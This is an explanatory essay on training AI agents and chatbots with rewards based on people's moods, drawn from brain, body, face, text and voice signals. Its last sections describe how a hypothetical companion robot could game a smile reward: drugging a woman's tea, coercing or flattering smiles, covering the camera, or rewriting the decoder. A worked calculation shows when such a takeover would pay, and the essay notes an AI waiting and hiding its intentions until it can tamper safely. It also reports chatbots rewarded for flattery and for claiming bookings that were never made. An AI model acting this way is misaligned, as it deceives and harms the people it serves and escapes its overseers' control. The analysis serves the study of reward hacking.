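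*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) describes NEURO-LOOP, a system that used recordings from 21 of these participants to train a robot on the cube task. Its two-class decoders reached F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.72, against about 0.50 for guessing. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. With three classes of action, the scores dropped to between 0.47 and 0.50, against 0.33 for guessing.

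The robot learned partly from its own attempts and partly from the recorded ones, and the decoder's output could adjust a number inside the learning algorithm:

n = (x + c × μ) × β

In this formula, x is the number to adjust, c is the decoder's confidence, μ (mu) is the typical value of x for actions in the class the decoder picked, and β (beta) is a scaling factor. Suppose the robot expects a return of 2 from a move, the decoder is 70 per cent confident that the move was good, and good moves have a typical value of 1.5. With β at 1, the estimate rises to 2 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 3.05, which makes the robot more likely to choose that move.

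Adjusting these value estimates clearly improved learning. Adjusting how often the robot studied each recorded move helped a little, and adjusting the reward itself made little or no difference, a discouraging result for anyone who hopes to reward robots with brain signals. Santaniello and colleagues think changing the value estimates works best because it acts most directly on the robot's choices. When they added random errors to the decoder's output, the gains shrank as the errors increased, which suggests that the gains came from the decoder's information. The signal helped most at the very start of training and stopped helping once the robot could succeed in more than about a fifth of its attempts.

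The decoders learned from labels that recorded how well the robot's action compared with those of well-trained agents, not what the person thought or felt about it. Someone who was delighted to see the arm fling the cube would get the same label as someone who winced, and Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not match people's judgments. The decoders also worked poorly on people they had not been trained on. In the dataset study, they scored only 0.53 and 0.54 for such people on the robot task, barely better than guessing, and calibrating them with a fifth of the new person's data raised this to no more than 0.57.

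### Systems that aim at a bodily state

In a smaller group of systems, the body's response is the goal. The clearest example is *Spiders Based on Anxiety*, a 2024 paper on a virtual reality treatment that gradually exposes patients to the spiders they fear. A learning agent, rather than the therapist, chooses the spiders. It estimates the patient's anxiety from physiological measures and tries to bring it to a level set by the therapist and hold it there for a set time. People reacted differently to the same changes in the spiders, so the agent has to learn about each patient separately.

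This agent aims for a set level of anxiety, which is safer than aiming for the maximum. An agent told to make anxiety as high as possible would keep looking for worse spiders, whereas this one has to ease off when the patient becomes too frightened. It does not aim for pleasure, since the fear is meant to help cure the patient.

Music can play the part of the spiders. *Perception-Guided EEG Analysis* (2025) describes an agent that reads a listener's state from EEG and changes the drumming to guide them towards a target state. It can speed up or slow down the beat by five beats a minute, or switch between styles such as jazz and hip-hop. Its reward is

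R = λ₁ × (1 − mismatch) − λ₂ × transition loss

The mismatch compares the model's reading of the listener with the listener's own feedback, so it rewards the system for reading the listener correctly. The system scores well on it even if the listener is tense, as long as the model reads them as tense. Any incentive to change the listener's state must therefore come from the transition loss, a penalty tied to the move from one state to another.

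Other systems respond to the body without the same kind of learned reward. *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction* describes a storytelling robot by Szafir and Mutlu that monitored students' attention using EEG. Whenever attention dropped below a threshold, the robot spoke louder, made more eye contact or nodded. These students remembered more of the story than students who got the same cues at random moments. *EarStreAM* (2026) uses earphones that sense the wearer's body and a language model that writes meditation guidance to suit their stress at work. *NieNie* (2025) uses rhythm and a language model for stress relief, and it cites earlier games that responded to players' bodies. It reports that one of those games improved players' control of their emotions and kept them coming back, two results that a designer could easily confuse.

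### Do meditation wearables reward the wrong thing?

In biofeedback the person does the learning. A device measures something in the body, decides whether the reading is good, and plays a pleasant sound or awards points when it is. Over many sessions the wearer gets better at producing good readings. Bose (2026), in *Why Meditation Wearables Fail*, argues that this makes the wearer's brain the agent, and that current devices give it the wrong reward. In symbols:

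arg max E[R_proxy] ≠ arg max E[V_target]

The left side is the strategy that gets the highest expected score from the device, and the right side is the strategy that brings the most real benefit, such as being less easily distracted or upset. Bose expects the wearer to drift towards the first.

This can go wrong in several ways. The reading may be a poor measure of the benefit. The Muse headband plays soothing sounds when the EEG looks calm, but the EEG also looks calm during drowsiness and mild dissociation. A wearer may also find a shortcut, since small jaw movements alter the EEG and breathing six times a minute earns a high score on heart-rate devices. Bose has used one of these devices, the Unyte IOM2, and points out that a user can do well while planning a shopping list. The shortcut that worries Bose most is suppression, in which the wearer learns to reduce the signs of an emotion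 without dealing with it. Even a wearer who learns to be calm with the device on may be no calmer without it.

Bose's paper is an argument with no new data, so it can't show how many wearers take these shortcuts. Some of the research it cites is evidence against the argument. Pooled studies of heart-rate biofeedback find moderate improvements in stress and anxiety, so the heart-rate reading is at least related to something people want. Reviews of neurofeedback support Bose better, because they find that people can change the targeted brain signals during a session but that the mental health benefits are inconsistent. Many of the studies also lack a proper sham condition.

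As an alternative, Bose proposes a device that detects only when attention starts to wander and marks that moment with a neutral tone. It would award no points and play no soothing sounds. It would not use slow signals such as heart rate for detection, and software could not adjust any electrical stimulator in response to the readings. The trial would last ten weeks, the last two without the device, and would test whether wearers end up noticing their own distraction sooner than they did at the start.

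Removing the points doesn't remove the incentive, though, because a tone that interrupts a quiet session is mildly unpleasant. A wearer who happens to find a jaw position that silences it has found the same shortcut as before. The final two weeks should expose this, because the trick doesn't help without the device. But with the sensors gone, the only way to find out when someone's mind wandered is to ask them.

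## How are chatbots rewarded for the mood in people's words and voices?

A chatbot can estimate a person's mood from what they type or say, without a sensor on the body. The first researchers to reward chatbots for users' mood measured it from real people's replies. Most recent systems instead train with a user simulator, a language model that plays a human user and reports feelings, so their reward doesn't come from a person.

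### Laughter in the transcript

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on a fixed set of recorded conversations with people. They computed the rewards from the transcripts, using signs such as the sentiment and laughter in users' replies, so they could score the same conversations for several goals without recruiting anyone again.

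Learning from a fixed record is hard because the chatbot cannot try a new reply and see what happens. It chose each word from a vocabulary of about 20,000, so almost every possible reply is missing from the record, and it can only guess how much reward the missing replies would lead to. If a guess is too high, nothing corrects it, and the chatbot learns to prefer replies that nobody has reacted to. Jaques and colleagues made the estimates pessimistic. They switched off random parts of the network to see how much its answers varied, and used a low value where the network was unsure. In live conversations with people, the resulting chatbots did significantly better than ones trained with earlier methods for recorded data. This result supports the learning method more than it supports rewarding mood.

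Unlike a thumbs-up, a sentiment reward counts any mood in the user's words, so someone who types "I got the job!" rewards whatever the chatbot wrote just before.

Speech also carries mood in its tone. Hume AI, a company that makes voice software, has said that its product learns from users' vocal reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". The phrase describes an aim, which taken literally would mean a hedonic reward applied to real customers. To turn that aim into a reward, somebody has to decide which sounds count as happiness, whether the software learns during calls or from recordings, and what else the reward includes.

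### A simulated user with a score out of 100

Most of this work builds on a simulated user that began as a test. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025) introduced the SAGE benchmark, in which a language model plays a person who wants to talk about something upsetting. The researchers used it to compare 18 models and suggested training chatbots directly on its score. A team at the Chinese technology company Tencent soon did so in *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025).

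There are 500 scenarios for training and another 100 for testing. Each simulated user has a personality, a detailed background story and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen attentively. The language model DeepSeek-V3 plays the user and must not reveal the intention, so the chatbot has to guess it. After every reply, DeepSeek-V3 writes an analysis of what the chatbot meant, whether the reply suits the hidden intention, what the user is thinking and how the user feels about the reply. It then rates the change in the user's emotion from −10 to +10. The program adds this number to a running score between 0 and 100, and DeepSeek-V3 writes the user's next message to match.

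At 100, the user thanks the chatbot and says goodbye. If the score falls very low, the user breaks off. Otherwise the conversation stops after ten turns at most, although the paper's list of training settings gives eight. The reward for the whole conversation is

reward = final emotion score / 100

Suppose the score starts at 50 and the first four replies change it by +8, −5, +10 and −3. If the conversation stopped there, the score would be 60 and the reward 0.6. A conversation that fell to 20 halfway through and recovered to 60 would earn the same 0.6. Under Kahneman's sum of moments, the bad stretch would lower that conversation's total.

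The simulator's instructions define emotion as whether the character enjoys and is engaged in the conversation. This is narrower than happiness because it leaves out the rest of the user's day. A fully satisfied user ends the conversation, so this reward gives a chatbot no incentive to keep someone talking once the score reaches 100.

The 500 training scenarios are spread almost evenly over eight kinds of hidden intention. In 66 of them, the user believes they did nothing wrong and wants the chatbot to agree. In another 57, the user wants sincere praise for something they did. The simulator scores each reply by how well it fits the intention, so the chatbot is rewarded for agreeing with users who believe they are blameless, whether or not they are. But flattery isn't rewarded in every scenario. In 66, the user wants a critical analysis of what went wrong, and in another 66 they want help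 reflecting on their own part in it.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Its score on the SAGE benchmark, the average final emotion across 100 test scenarios, rose from 13.3 to 79.2. The share of its conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger Google model that led the benchmark in June 2025, scored 82.4. The small model kept most of its other abilities, and its mathematics score fell slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

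The improvement carried over only partly to ordinary chat, where simulated users might want to talk about a hobby or wait for the chatbot to lead. The score there rose from 37.8 to 62.1, compared with 83.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 30 per cent of conversations still ended badly.

These figures are for the best version, which wrote out its thoughts about the user before each reply. A version trained the same way without that step reached 61.7 and tended to settle on safe, generic lines such as "I'm here for you".

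Training also shifted the chatbot from offering solutions toward offering empathy. On a scale from −5 for solutions to +5 for empathy, it moved from near the solution end to about +4. Praise and deep empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare. Advice lowered the simulated users' scores at first but raised them slightly by the end, which suggests that the chatbot had learned when to give it. The score doesn't show whether a real person with a real problem would be better off with less advice.

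### Comparing several replies to the same message

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, found a way to avoid rewarding a chatbot for good moods it did not cause. They used it in LUSTER, a chatbot that helps users with tasks such as finding and booking somewhere to stay. At each turn, the chatbot writes several alternative replies to the same message. A user simulator reacts to each one with an emotion from a list of seven, which includes satisfied, neutral, dissatisfied and abusive. Positive emotions count as +1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1. The reward, which the team calls the emotion advantage, compares each reply with the others:

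emotion advantage = (score for this reply − average score) / standard deviation

Suppose the user is annoyed about a lost booking. Three of four possible replies leave them dissatisfied (−1) and one calms them to neutral (0). The average score is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the calming reply a reward of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If the user has just had good news and all four replies get +1, the scores don't distinguish the replies, so the training discards the example.

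The chess companion's before-and-after reward could still include an improvement that would have happened anyway. Comparing different replies to the same message removes most of that error, but it works only with a simulator, because you can't restart a conversation with a real person to try four different replies.

The emotion advantage takes into account only the next message, so Feng and colleagues combined it with a second reward for completing the task. When they trained the chatbot without this second reward, simulated sentiment, averaged over each conversation on a scale from −1 to +1, rose to 0.404, from 0.327 for a version with no emotion training. The share of tasks completed fell from 54.4 to 49.0 per cent, and the chatbot more often left out or invented details. Feng and colleagues note that a simulated user can react well to a reply with false or missing information. For example,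 a traveller may be pleased to read that a room is booked when it isn't.

With both rewards, the chatbot completed 58.0 per cent of tasks and sentiment rose less, to 0.352. Mood and task completion do not always conflict, though. In a repeat of the experiment with a different language model, the emotion reward alone raised task completion slightly, from 47.2 to 49.8 per cent.

Unlike most of this research, the study also asked people how they felt. Paid participants used the chatbots for assigned tasks and then rated their mood on a five-point scale. The average was 4.22 for the full system and 4.05 for the version without emotion training, with about 100 ratings each. Feng and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage for the full system only over a third, older system, which scored 3.86. The version without emotion training also lacked the reward for completing tasks, so even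 a reliable difference in mood could have come from better service. The participants wrote much shorter messages than the simulator did, and short messages give a chatbot little evidence of mood.

### Three scores and a bystander

*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group from the Tencent team, argues that rewards based only on the user's reaction encourage replies that please without understanding. It starts from a psychological theory that describes empathy as a cycle in which one person understands another's feelings and expresses that understanding, and the other person takes it in. The chatbot first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. The language model GPT-4o-mini scores the analysis for understanding, the reply for how well it expresses that understanding, and the user's likely reaction to the reply. Only the reaction score represents how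 the user feels.

PERM combines the scores, which run from 0 to 1, with a harmonic mean:

empathy = 3 / (1/understanding + 1/expression + 1/reaction)

A warm reply that misreads the user might score 0.2 for understanding and 0.8 for each of the others. The ordinary average is 0.6, but the harmonic mean, which gives the empathy score, is 3 / (5 + 1.25 + 1.25) = 0.4. A reply with 0.6 on all three has the same ordinary average but a harmonic mean of 0.6. The chatbot can't make up for the misreading by adding warmth. Raising the warm reply's expression from 0.8 to a perfect 1 would increase its empathy score only to about 0.41, while raising its understanding from 0.2 to 0.4 would increase the score to 0.6.

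A simulated bystander, again GPT-4o-mini, then scores the reply as a piece of conversation. It marks down replies that are repetitive, long-winded, inaccurate or flattering. PERM subtracts half of whatever the reply falls short of a perfect bystander score:

reward = empathy − 0.5 × (1 − bystander score)

If the reply with an empathy score of 0.6 got 0.6 from the bystander, it would lose 0.2 and end with a reward of 0.4.

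The researchers tested PERM on EQ-Bench3, a benchmark of difficult social situations in which language models are also the judges. Training raised the score of the small Qwen model that Tencent also used from 60.1 to 66.6 out of 100. Removing the bystander raised the score for warmth from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 but lowered the overall score to 64.9, so the bystander had evidently curbed some of the gushing. Removing the score for understanding lowered the total most, to 62.3, while removing the score for the user's reaction lowered it only to 65.6. On this test, at least, checking whether the chatbot had understood the person helped more than estimating how the person would feel.

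In one study, 68 people compared replies to written scenarios for empathy. They preferred PERM's replies to the untrained model's in 62.5 per cent of comparisons on everyday scenarios and 68.8 per cent on the harder EQ-Bench3 scenarios. On the everyday scenarios, they were evenly split between PERM and a model trained with a general-purpose reward. Because they were judging written scenarios, their preferences don't show how the replies would have felt to someone living through the situation.

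The researchers also ran Tencent's released RLVER model on EQ-Bench3. Training had improved the model sixfold on its own benchmark, but it scored 61.8 on EQ-Bench3, only 1.7 points above the same model before training. Part of this difference may be because RLVER was built for longer conversations and trained on different scenarios.

### What is verifiable about a simulated feeling?

The V in RLVER stands for "verifiable", a term from training language models on mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer against the known solution or run the code to see whether it works. Wang and colleagues at Tencent use the word because each change in the emotion score follows from written reasoning about the user's personality and goals. They contrast this with a neural network that outputs a reward without explanation. With the written reasoning, a designer can see why a score dropped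 and notice if the reason is silly.

But nobody feels anything during the training. A language model produces both the expression and the score by predicting how an invented person would react. The program can check that it added +7 to 53 correctly, but not whether the +7 itself is accurate, because there is no person whose feelings it could match.

The evidence for the score's accuracy doesn't close this gap. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* reports that the scores agree strongly with the simulated users' inner thoughts, but the same simulation produces both. The Tencent team also cites a strong correlation with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, an established questionnaire about how understood a person feels in a relationship. That would be better evidence if real people had filled in the questionnaire about their own conversations.

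The simulated user's temperament also matters. The Tencent team built a stricter simulator that hides its feelings more and responds only when a reply addresses its hidden goal. On the same set of replies, the ordinary simulator's emotion rose after 52.4 per cent of them and the stricter one's after 33.1 per cent. The best RLVER model scored 79.2 with ordinary simulated users and 59.6 with strict ones. Wang and colleagues then trained a model on strict users from the start, and it did worse even with strict users, scoring 44.7. They suggest that a user who is hard to please gives a model too little feedback to learn from early in training. If so, designers have a practical reason to train on simulated users who are easier to please than the people their chatbots will meet.

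Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), at the AI companion company NatureSelect, call emotional conversation "non-verifiable" in *Echo-N1*. They criticise SAGE for using one model both to write the user's lines and to score the replies, which they think leaves room for collusion. In their own test, one model plays the user without access to the criteria, another steers the plot and a third judges. They argue that people often cannot say what kind of comfort they want, since someone who usually likes enthusiasm may prefer calm, practical help under stress. Their judge therefore infers the user's needs from the recent conversation and can overrule what the user has said about themselves.

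Echo-N1's reward uses two trained judges. One gives a point if a reply is more empathetic than a reference answer of middling quality, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other gives a point if the reply sounds as if a person wrote it. The team first tried ready-made models as judges of human tone, but the reward kept rising while the chatbot's replies became strange. In a test made from these replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 12.5 per cent correctly and GPT-5 28.1 per cent, although people could classify them easily.

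The team trained a judge on single sentences, and it got 90.6 per cent of these hard cases right. But when they used it as the reward, the chatbot learned to sound natural while ignoring the logic of the conversation. They settled on a judge that also reads the preceding messages. It got only 31.3 per cent of the hard cases right, but it was the only one that worked in training. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted how well it would work once a chatbot was being trained to score highly on it.

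The empathy judge had a related weakness. It agreed with the preferred answer in 93.3 per cent of cases like those in its training data, but in only 69 per cent when a different language model had written the replies. Training a chatbot changes how it writes, so its replies can become unlike those its judge was trained to score.

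## How well do these signals measure pleasure?

Simulated users have no feelings to check their mood scores against, but real people do, and psychologists have spent decades studying how closely faces, bodies and voices follow feelings. They distinguish a signal's reliability, which is how often people show it when they feel the emotion, from its specificity, which is how rarely they show it when they don't. If people smiled almost every time they were pleased but also smiled at everything else, an agent could learn little about their pleasure from a smile.

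### Faces

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on the faces that supposedly go with happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. It draws on a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 47 studies and 3,599 people. On average, people made the expected face 19 per cent of the times they felt the emotion. Across emotions, the figure ranged from 15 to 25 per cent.

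Durán and Fernández-Dols, who also did the earlier pooling, separated complete expressions from partial ones in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). The complete expression accompanied the emotion 13 per cent of the time on average, and counting partial versions raised this to 23 per cent. The correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly their faces showed it was 0.30, so differences in expression account for about 9 per cent of the variation in reported feeling.

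The size of that number is disputed. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), points out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76 per cent of the pooled effects in social and personality psychology. Both readings can be right, because a link can be strong for a field where most effects are weak and still be far too weak to score one person's feelings from one look at their face. Feelings are also measured imperfectly, usually by people's own ratings, and errors in those ratings would make the link look weaker than it is.

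Happiness is one of the emotions that faces show more reliably. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotions. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity.

Barrett and colleagues describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Most of the winners did not show a Duchenne smile, which raises the lips and cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and which many people take as a sign of real happiness. In the first study, 8 of 55 winners smiled this way, all while interacting with somebody. In the second, 25 of 119 did. Whether a fighter was facing an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being.

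People also smile when they are not pleased, so a smile detector would sometimes score disappointment as pleasure. The psychologist Pamela Cole promised preschool children a reward for finishing a task, then gave them a beautifully wrapped package containing something like broken sunglasses. In front of a friendly adult, the children smiled and said thank you, often while looking down, slumping and making negative remarks about the present.

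One explanation, in *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, is that whether an emotion shows depends on the costs and benefits of displaying it to others. If so, a person watching a comedy alone with a robot may enjoy it as much as they would with a friend but smile less, because no other person is there to see the smile.

### One face or a hundred

Other researchers think the six stock faces are the wrong thing to test. Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) proposed a much larger map of emotions in *Mapping the Passions*, their reply to Barrett's review. This line of work has produced the results most favourable to reading faces. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, researchers recorded people in North America, Europe and Japan as they watched 2,185 short videos. The average facial response to a video predicted the average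 feeling it produced very accurately, but individuals varied a great deal.

Averaging over many people can make a weak signal strong. Suppose one viewer's face correlates 0.3 with the feeling that a video typically produces, and the rest is noise that differs at random from viewer to viewer. The average of 100 faces would correlate about 0.95 with that feeling. So a studio testing a trailer on a hundred people can learn a lot from their faces, but a robot watching one listener has only a signal with a correlation of 0.3.

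This is less of a problem for an agent than it sounds, because training in effect averages over many reactions. An agent that tries the same joke on thousands of people will learn whether it tends to please them, as long as the errors in the signal are random.

The two camps also disagree about whether pleasantness is the right thing to measure. *Semantic Space Theory*, a later statement of the view Cowen shares with the psychologist Dacher Keltner, describes feelings as blends of 20 or more kinds of emotion and treats those kinds as more basic than valence and arousal. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* shows that such counts depend heavily on the statistical method, and reports Barrett's suspicion that the method behind this count favours the categories the researchers started with. A hedonist designer can accept either answer, because even if joy and relief are quite different feelings,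 both are pleasant, and the designer only needs to know how pleasant.

### Hearts, skin and brains

Four meta-analyses have looked for bodily patterns that mark particular emotions. The largest, which Siegel, Barrett and others published in 2018, pooled more than 200 experiments with over 20,000 participants. It found that heart rate, breathing and skin conductance did not mark any emotion consistently or specifically, alone or in combination. In anger, for example, blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same.

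These analyses compared categories such as anger and fear, so they do not directly test how well bodily signals measure pleasure. But Barrett and colleagues favour an explanation that is also relevant to pleasure, which is that the heart and lungs supply what the muscles need now or are about to need. An angry person who shouts will therefore have a different pulse from one who freezes. To infer pleasure from a pulse, a decoder would need information about what the person was doing and why.

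Single studies often find a bodily pattern that separates one emotion from another, but the next study finds a different pattern, even with the same methods and stimuli. Brain scans have the same problem. Consistent with this, the fNIRS decoders for robots did little better than chance on people they had not been trained on.

Pleasure may still leave a trace in the body. Barrett and colleagues think valence and arousal probably summarise sensations from inside the body, although nobody knows how the physical sensation becomes a feeling. They allow that current instruments may be too crude. More sensors may also help. Becerra, Cobos and Lang (2025) reviewed 54 studies of online learners in *Enhancing Online Learning by Integrating Biosensors and Multimodal Learning Analytics* and found that combining sources generally works better than relying on one. However, those studies mostly tried to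 detect things like attention, which is easier to check than enjoyment.

Bodily sensors alone may remain unable to make some distinctions. Bose, who criticised meditation wearables, sorts their targets by how measurable they are, and says no current wearable can tell equanimity from suppressed emotion. A wearer who is at peace and one who is holding down their anger give similar readings. Bose considers the wearers' own reports essential for telling them apart, though he expects that behavioural tests, such as reaction times, may eventually help.

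### Words and voices

Cole's children said thank you, so a transcript of the scene would mislead a text decoder just as their smiles misled the camera. Polite thanks are hard for any decoder to detect because they can use the same words as sincere thanks. Callers say "That's great, thanks for your help" at the end of good customer-service calls and also at the end of bad ones they have given up on.

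Irony is a different problem, because people's words express the opposite of what they feel. A program that scores text word by word will probably rate "Oh brilliant, another update" as positive. A language model is much more likely to recognize the irony if it reads the whole conversation, including the part where the last three updates broke the user's printer. People use context too. In the Kuleshov effect, which goes back to a Soviet filmmaker's experiments, viewers read different emotions into the same neutral face depending on whether they have just seen a bowl of soup or a dead woman in a coffin.

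A voice adds tone to the words, so a sigh after "that's great" could reveal that the caller isn't pleased. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro defend the idea that emotions have distinctive signals, but they accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and they also look for signals in voice, gaze, touch and movement.

However, much of the research on faces and voices measures what other people see or hear in them. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression, including joy, calmness and contentment, had highly similar meanings across cultures. This is good evidence that people in different countries read faces in similar ways, but it does not show that the person making the face felt what the viewers saw. A decoder trained on viewers' judgments learns to make the same guesses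 they do. Those guesses can be wrong when someone smiles to mislead the viewer, as in Cole's experiment.

Culture also affects how much people show. Many facial expressions in the video study were subtler in Japan than in North America and Europe. If an agent were rewarded for the strength of a smile, it might earn less from a Japanese listener than from an equally amused American. If it could choose its audience, it would learn to choose the American. Verbal reports are hard to translate because many languages have emotion words with no single English equivalent. People with alexithymia have trouble putting their feelings into words in any language.

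### What decoder accuracy means

A face decoder has to detect which muscles moved and then infer the feeling from the movement. Published accuracy figures often cover only the first step. Barrett and colleagues report that software matched expert human coders more than 90 per cent of the time on well-lit, posed faces seen from the front. In a 2017 contest of 38 algorithms on less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83 per cent and the F1 score was under 0.65. Face software has very likely improved since then.

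Detecting muscle movements more accurately would not strengthen the link between the movement and the feeling. A program that detected smiles perfectly would still count the smiles of children with broken sunglasses as pleasure. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) notes that the developers of several automatic tools took this link for granted while psychologists were still arguing about it.

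Designers could train a decoder on people's own reports of how they feel instead of on muscle activity, but the decoder could be no better than those reports, and testers would have nothing more trustworthy to check it against. When no report is available, researchers rely on their own judgment, which can be wrong. One team described brow-knitting in 20-week-old fetuses during ultrasound scans as an expression of distress, although the mothers were resting, nothing was disturbing the fetuses, and the same fetuses also made smiling movements.

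### What a smile is worth

Bayes' rule shows how reliability and specificity combine. Suppose a person is pleased in half of all moments, and smiles in 60 per cent of the pleased moments and 20 per cent of the others. The probability that a smile means pleasure is

P(pleased | smile) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Out of 100 moments, a person smiles in 40 and is pleased in 30 of those. The absence of a smile is weaker evidence about pleasure, because the person is also pleased in 20 of the other 60 moments.

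These rates are only an illustration. The 20 per cent is assumed, because most studies do not report how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion. The answer also depends on how often the person is pleased. In a dentist's chair, where perhaps one moment in ten is pleasant, the same rates would give 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18), so a smile would mean pleasure only a quarter of the time.

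Now suppose that an agent, rewarded for smiles, learns to draw polite ones. It might make small jokes that call for a courteous response, or pause and look expectant. The person now smiles in 50 per cent of the unpleased moments instead of 20, and everything else stays the same:

P(pleased | smile) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25) ≈ 0.55

A smile is now only slightly better than chance as evidence of pleasure. The person smiles in 55 of every 100 moments, up from 40, so an agent that gets one point per smile collects over a third more reward, even though the person is pleased no more often than before.

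The decoder still detects every smile, and a test before training would have found, correctly, that a smile meant pleasure 75 per cent of the time. But that figure described how people smiled around an agent that had not yet learned to make them smile. A signal that is valid when someone only observes it can lose its validity once an agent is trained to raise it, a problem that Bose and others call Goodhart's law. A designer therefore has to check the signal against people's reports again after training, and keep checking for as long as the agent keeps learning.

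Polite smiles could do some good by themselves, since smiling might lift a person's mood. *A Meta-Analysis of the Facial Feedback Literature* (Coles, 2017) pooled the experiments on this idea and found that facial expressions have small and variable effects on feeling. Any such lift would make these smiles slightly less empty, but would not make up for a fall from 75 to 55 per cent.

### What a perfect reading would miss

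With an error-free version of Edgeworth's hedonimeter, an agent could measure exactly how pleasant each moment is for a person, but not what that moment will lead to. A third glass of wine may be pleasant all evening and then cause a hangover that outweighs the pleasure. Piano practice can be dull for years before playing becomes a joy.

In principle, the return accounts for delayed effects because it adds up future rewards. In practice, it includes only feelings that occur while the sensor is still recording, and discounting can reduce even those to almost nothing. If an agent acts once a second with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward ten minutes away counts for about 0.2 per cent of its value, and tomorrow's hangover counts for practically nothing. For a headache twelve hours later to keep half its weight, the discount factor would have to be about 0.999984. The agent would also have to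 work out which of its 43,200 actions in that time had caused the headache.

The reading also leaves out other people. If the agent keeps a father laughing at his screen through dinner, the instrument records his pleasure but not his daughter's disappointment. It also doesn't record what he would have felt at the table. The evening might score 0.7 with the agent and might have scored 0.9 without it, but even a perfect instrument would show only the 0.7. He might even keep wanting more of the screen after he had stopped enjoying it.

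## Why would an agent produce the signal rather than the happiness?

Training favours whatever raises the score, and a smile score can rise without anyone becoming happier. Suppose a companion robot lives with a woman called Joan. It can talk, fetch things, order from shops, and control the lights and music. A camera films Joan's face while she is at home, a decoder scores each moment for smiling from 0 to 1, and each evening the robot receives the day's average as its reward. The joke teller could only pick from prepared material, but this robot can do many things, and several of them would raise the average.

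### Six ways to a higher score

The companion can act at any link of the chain that runs from Joan's situation to the reward.

The agent could improve Joan's life by getting her hearing aid repaired so that she enjoys conversation again, or by finding her a choir to join. The designer hoped for this, but it is slow, and the camera misses much of the benefit because Joan is at the choir when she smiles.

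The agent can cause the feeling by acting on Joan's brain, for instance by putting a euphoric drug in her tea. She then feels wonderful and smiles.

The agent can change the person. Joan is frustrated because she wants to play the piano as well as she did at thirty. If the companion talks her out of that ambition, she becomes easier to please and smiles more, though her playing is no better.

An agent can get someone to smile by flattering or coercing them. Joan smiles politely at compliments, and she would probably manage a smile if the companion refused to make lunch until she did.

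It can show the camera a picture by taping a photograph of Joan laughing over the lens.

Finally, it can alter the decoder so that the program gives 1 whatever the camera films.

The numbers in the table are invented. Without the companion, Joan's felt pleasure and her smile score would both be 0.40.

| Route | Link it acts on | Felt pleasure (rank) | Measured score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve her life | Situation | 0.70 (3rd) | 0.60 (6th) |
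| Induce the feeling | Felt experience | 0.95 (1st) | 0.90 (3rd) |
| Change the person | Felt experience | 0.85 (2nd) | 0.80 (4th) |
| Force or flatter out a smile | Expression | 0.30 (6th) | 0.75 (5th) |
| Show the camera a picture | Sensor reading | 0.40 (joint 4th) | 0.95 (2nd) |
| Alter the decoder | Decoder score | 0.40 (joint 4th) | 1.00 (1st) |

Improving Joan's life ranks third for pleasure and last for score. The two routes with the highest scores leave her exactly as happy as before the robot arrived. Other numbers would change the order in the middle of the table, but the top of the score column would be hard to change, because a photograph of Joan laughing always shows a smile and Joan herself spends some time not smiling even on a very good day.

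### When a costly takeover pays

The table leaves out what each route costs. Suppose that altering the decoder takes the companion ten days, during which it neglects Joan and scores nothing. After that it scores 1.0 every day. The alternative is to go on improving her life for a steady 0.6. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, the two returns are

steady 0.6: 0.6 / (1 − 0.99) = 60

takeover: 0.99¹⁰ × 1.0 / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 0.904 × 100 ≈ 90

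The takeover is worth 1.5 times as much as not attempting it, and would still be worth slightly more if it took 50 days. An agent that counted only today's reward would refuse, because it would get 0 today by attempting the takeover and 0.6 otherwise.

Whether the companion takes over the decoder depends on the discount factor and the risk. At a factor of 0.9 a day, the steady reward of 0.6 is worth 6 and the takeover about 3.5, so the companion leaves the decoder alone. A ten-day takeover becomes worth more when the factor is above about 0.95. If failure meant being switched off for good, the companion would need about a two in three chance of success to make the takeover worthwhile, even at 0.99.

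That last condition gives a patient agent a reason to wait until its chances improve. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day, each day of waiting reduces the value of a future reward by only 1%. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI that could one day tamper with its own reward would have reason to protect itself and hide its intentions until it had enough power to tamper safely.

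### The delusion box

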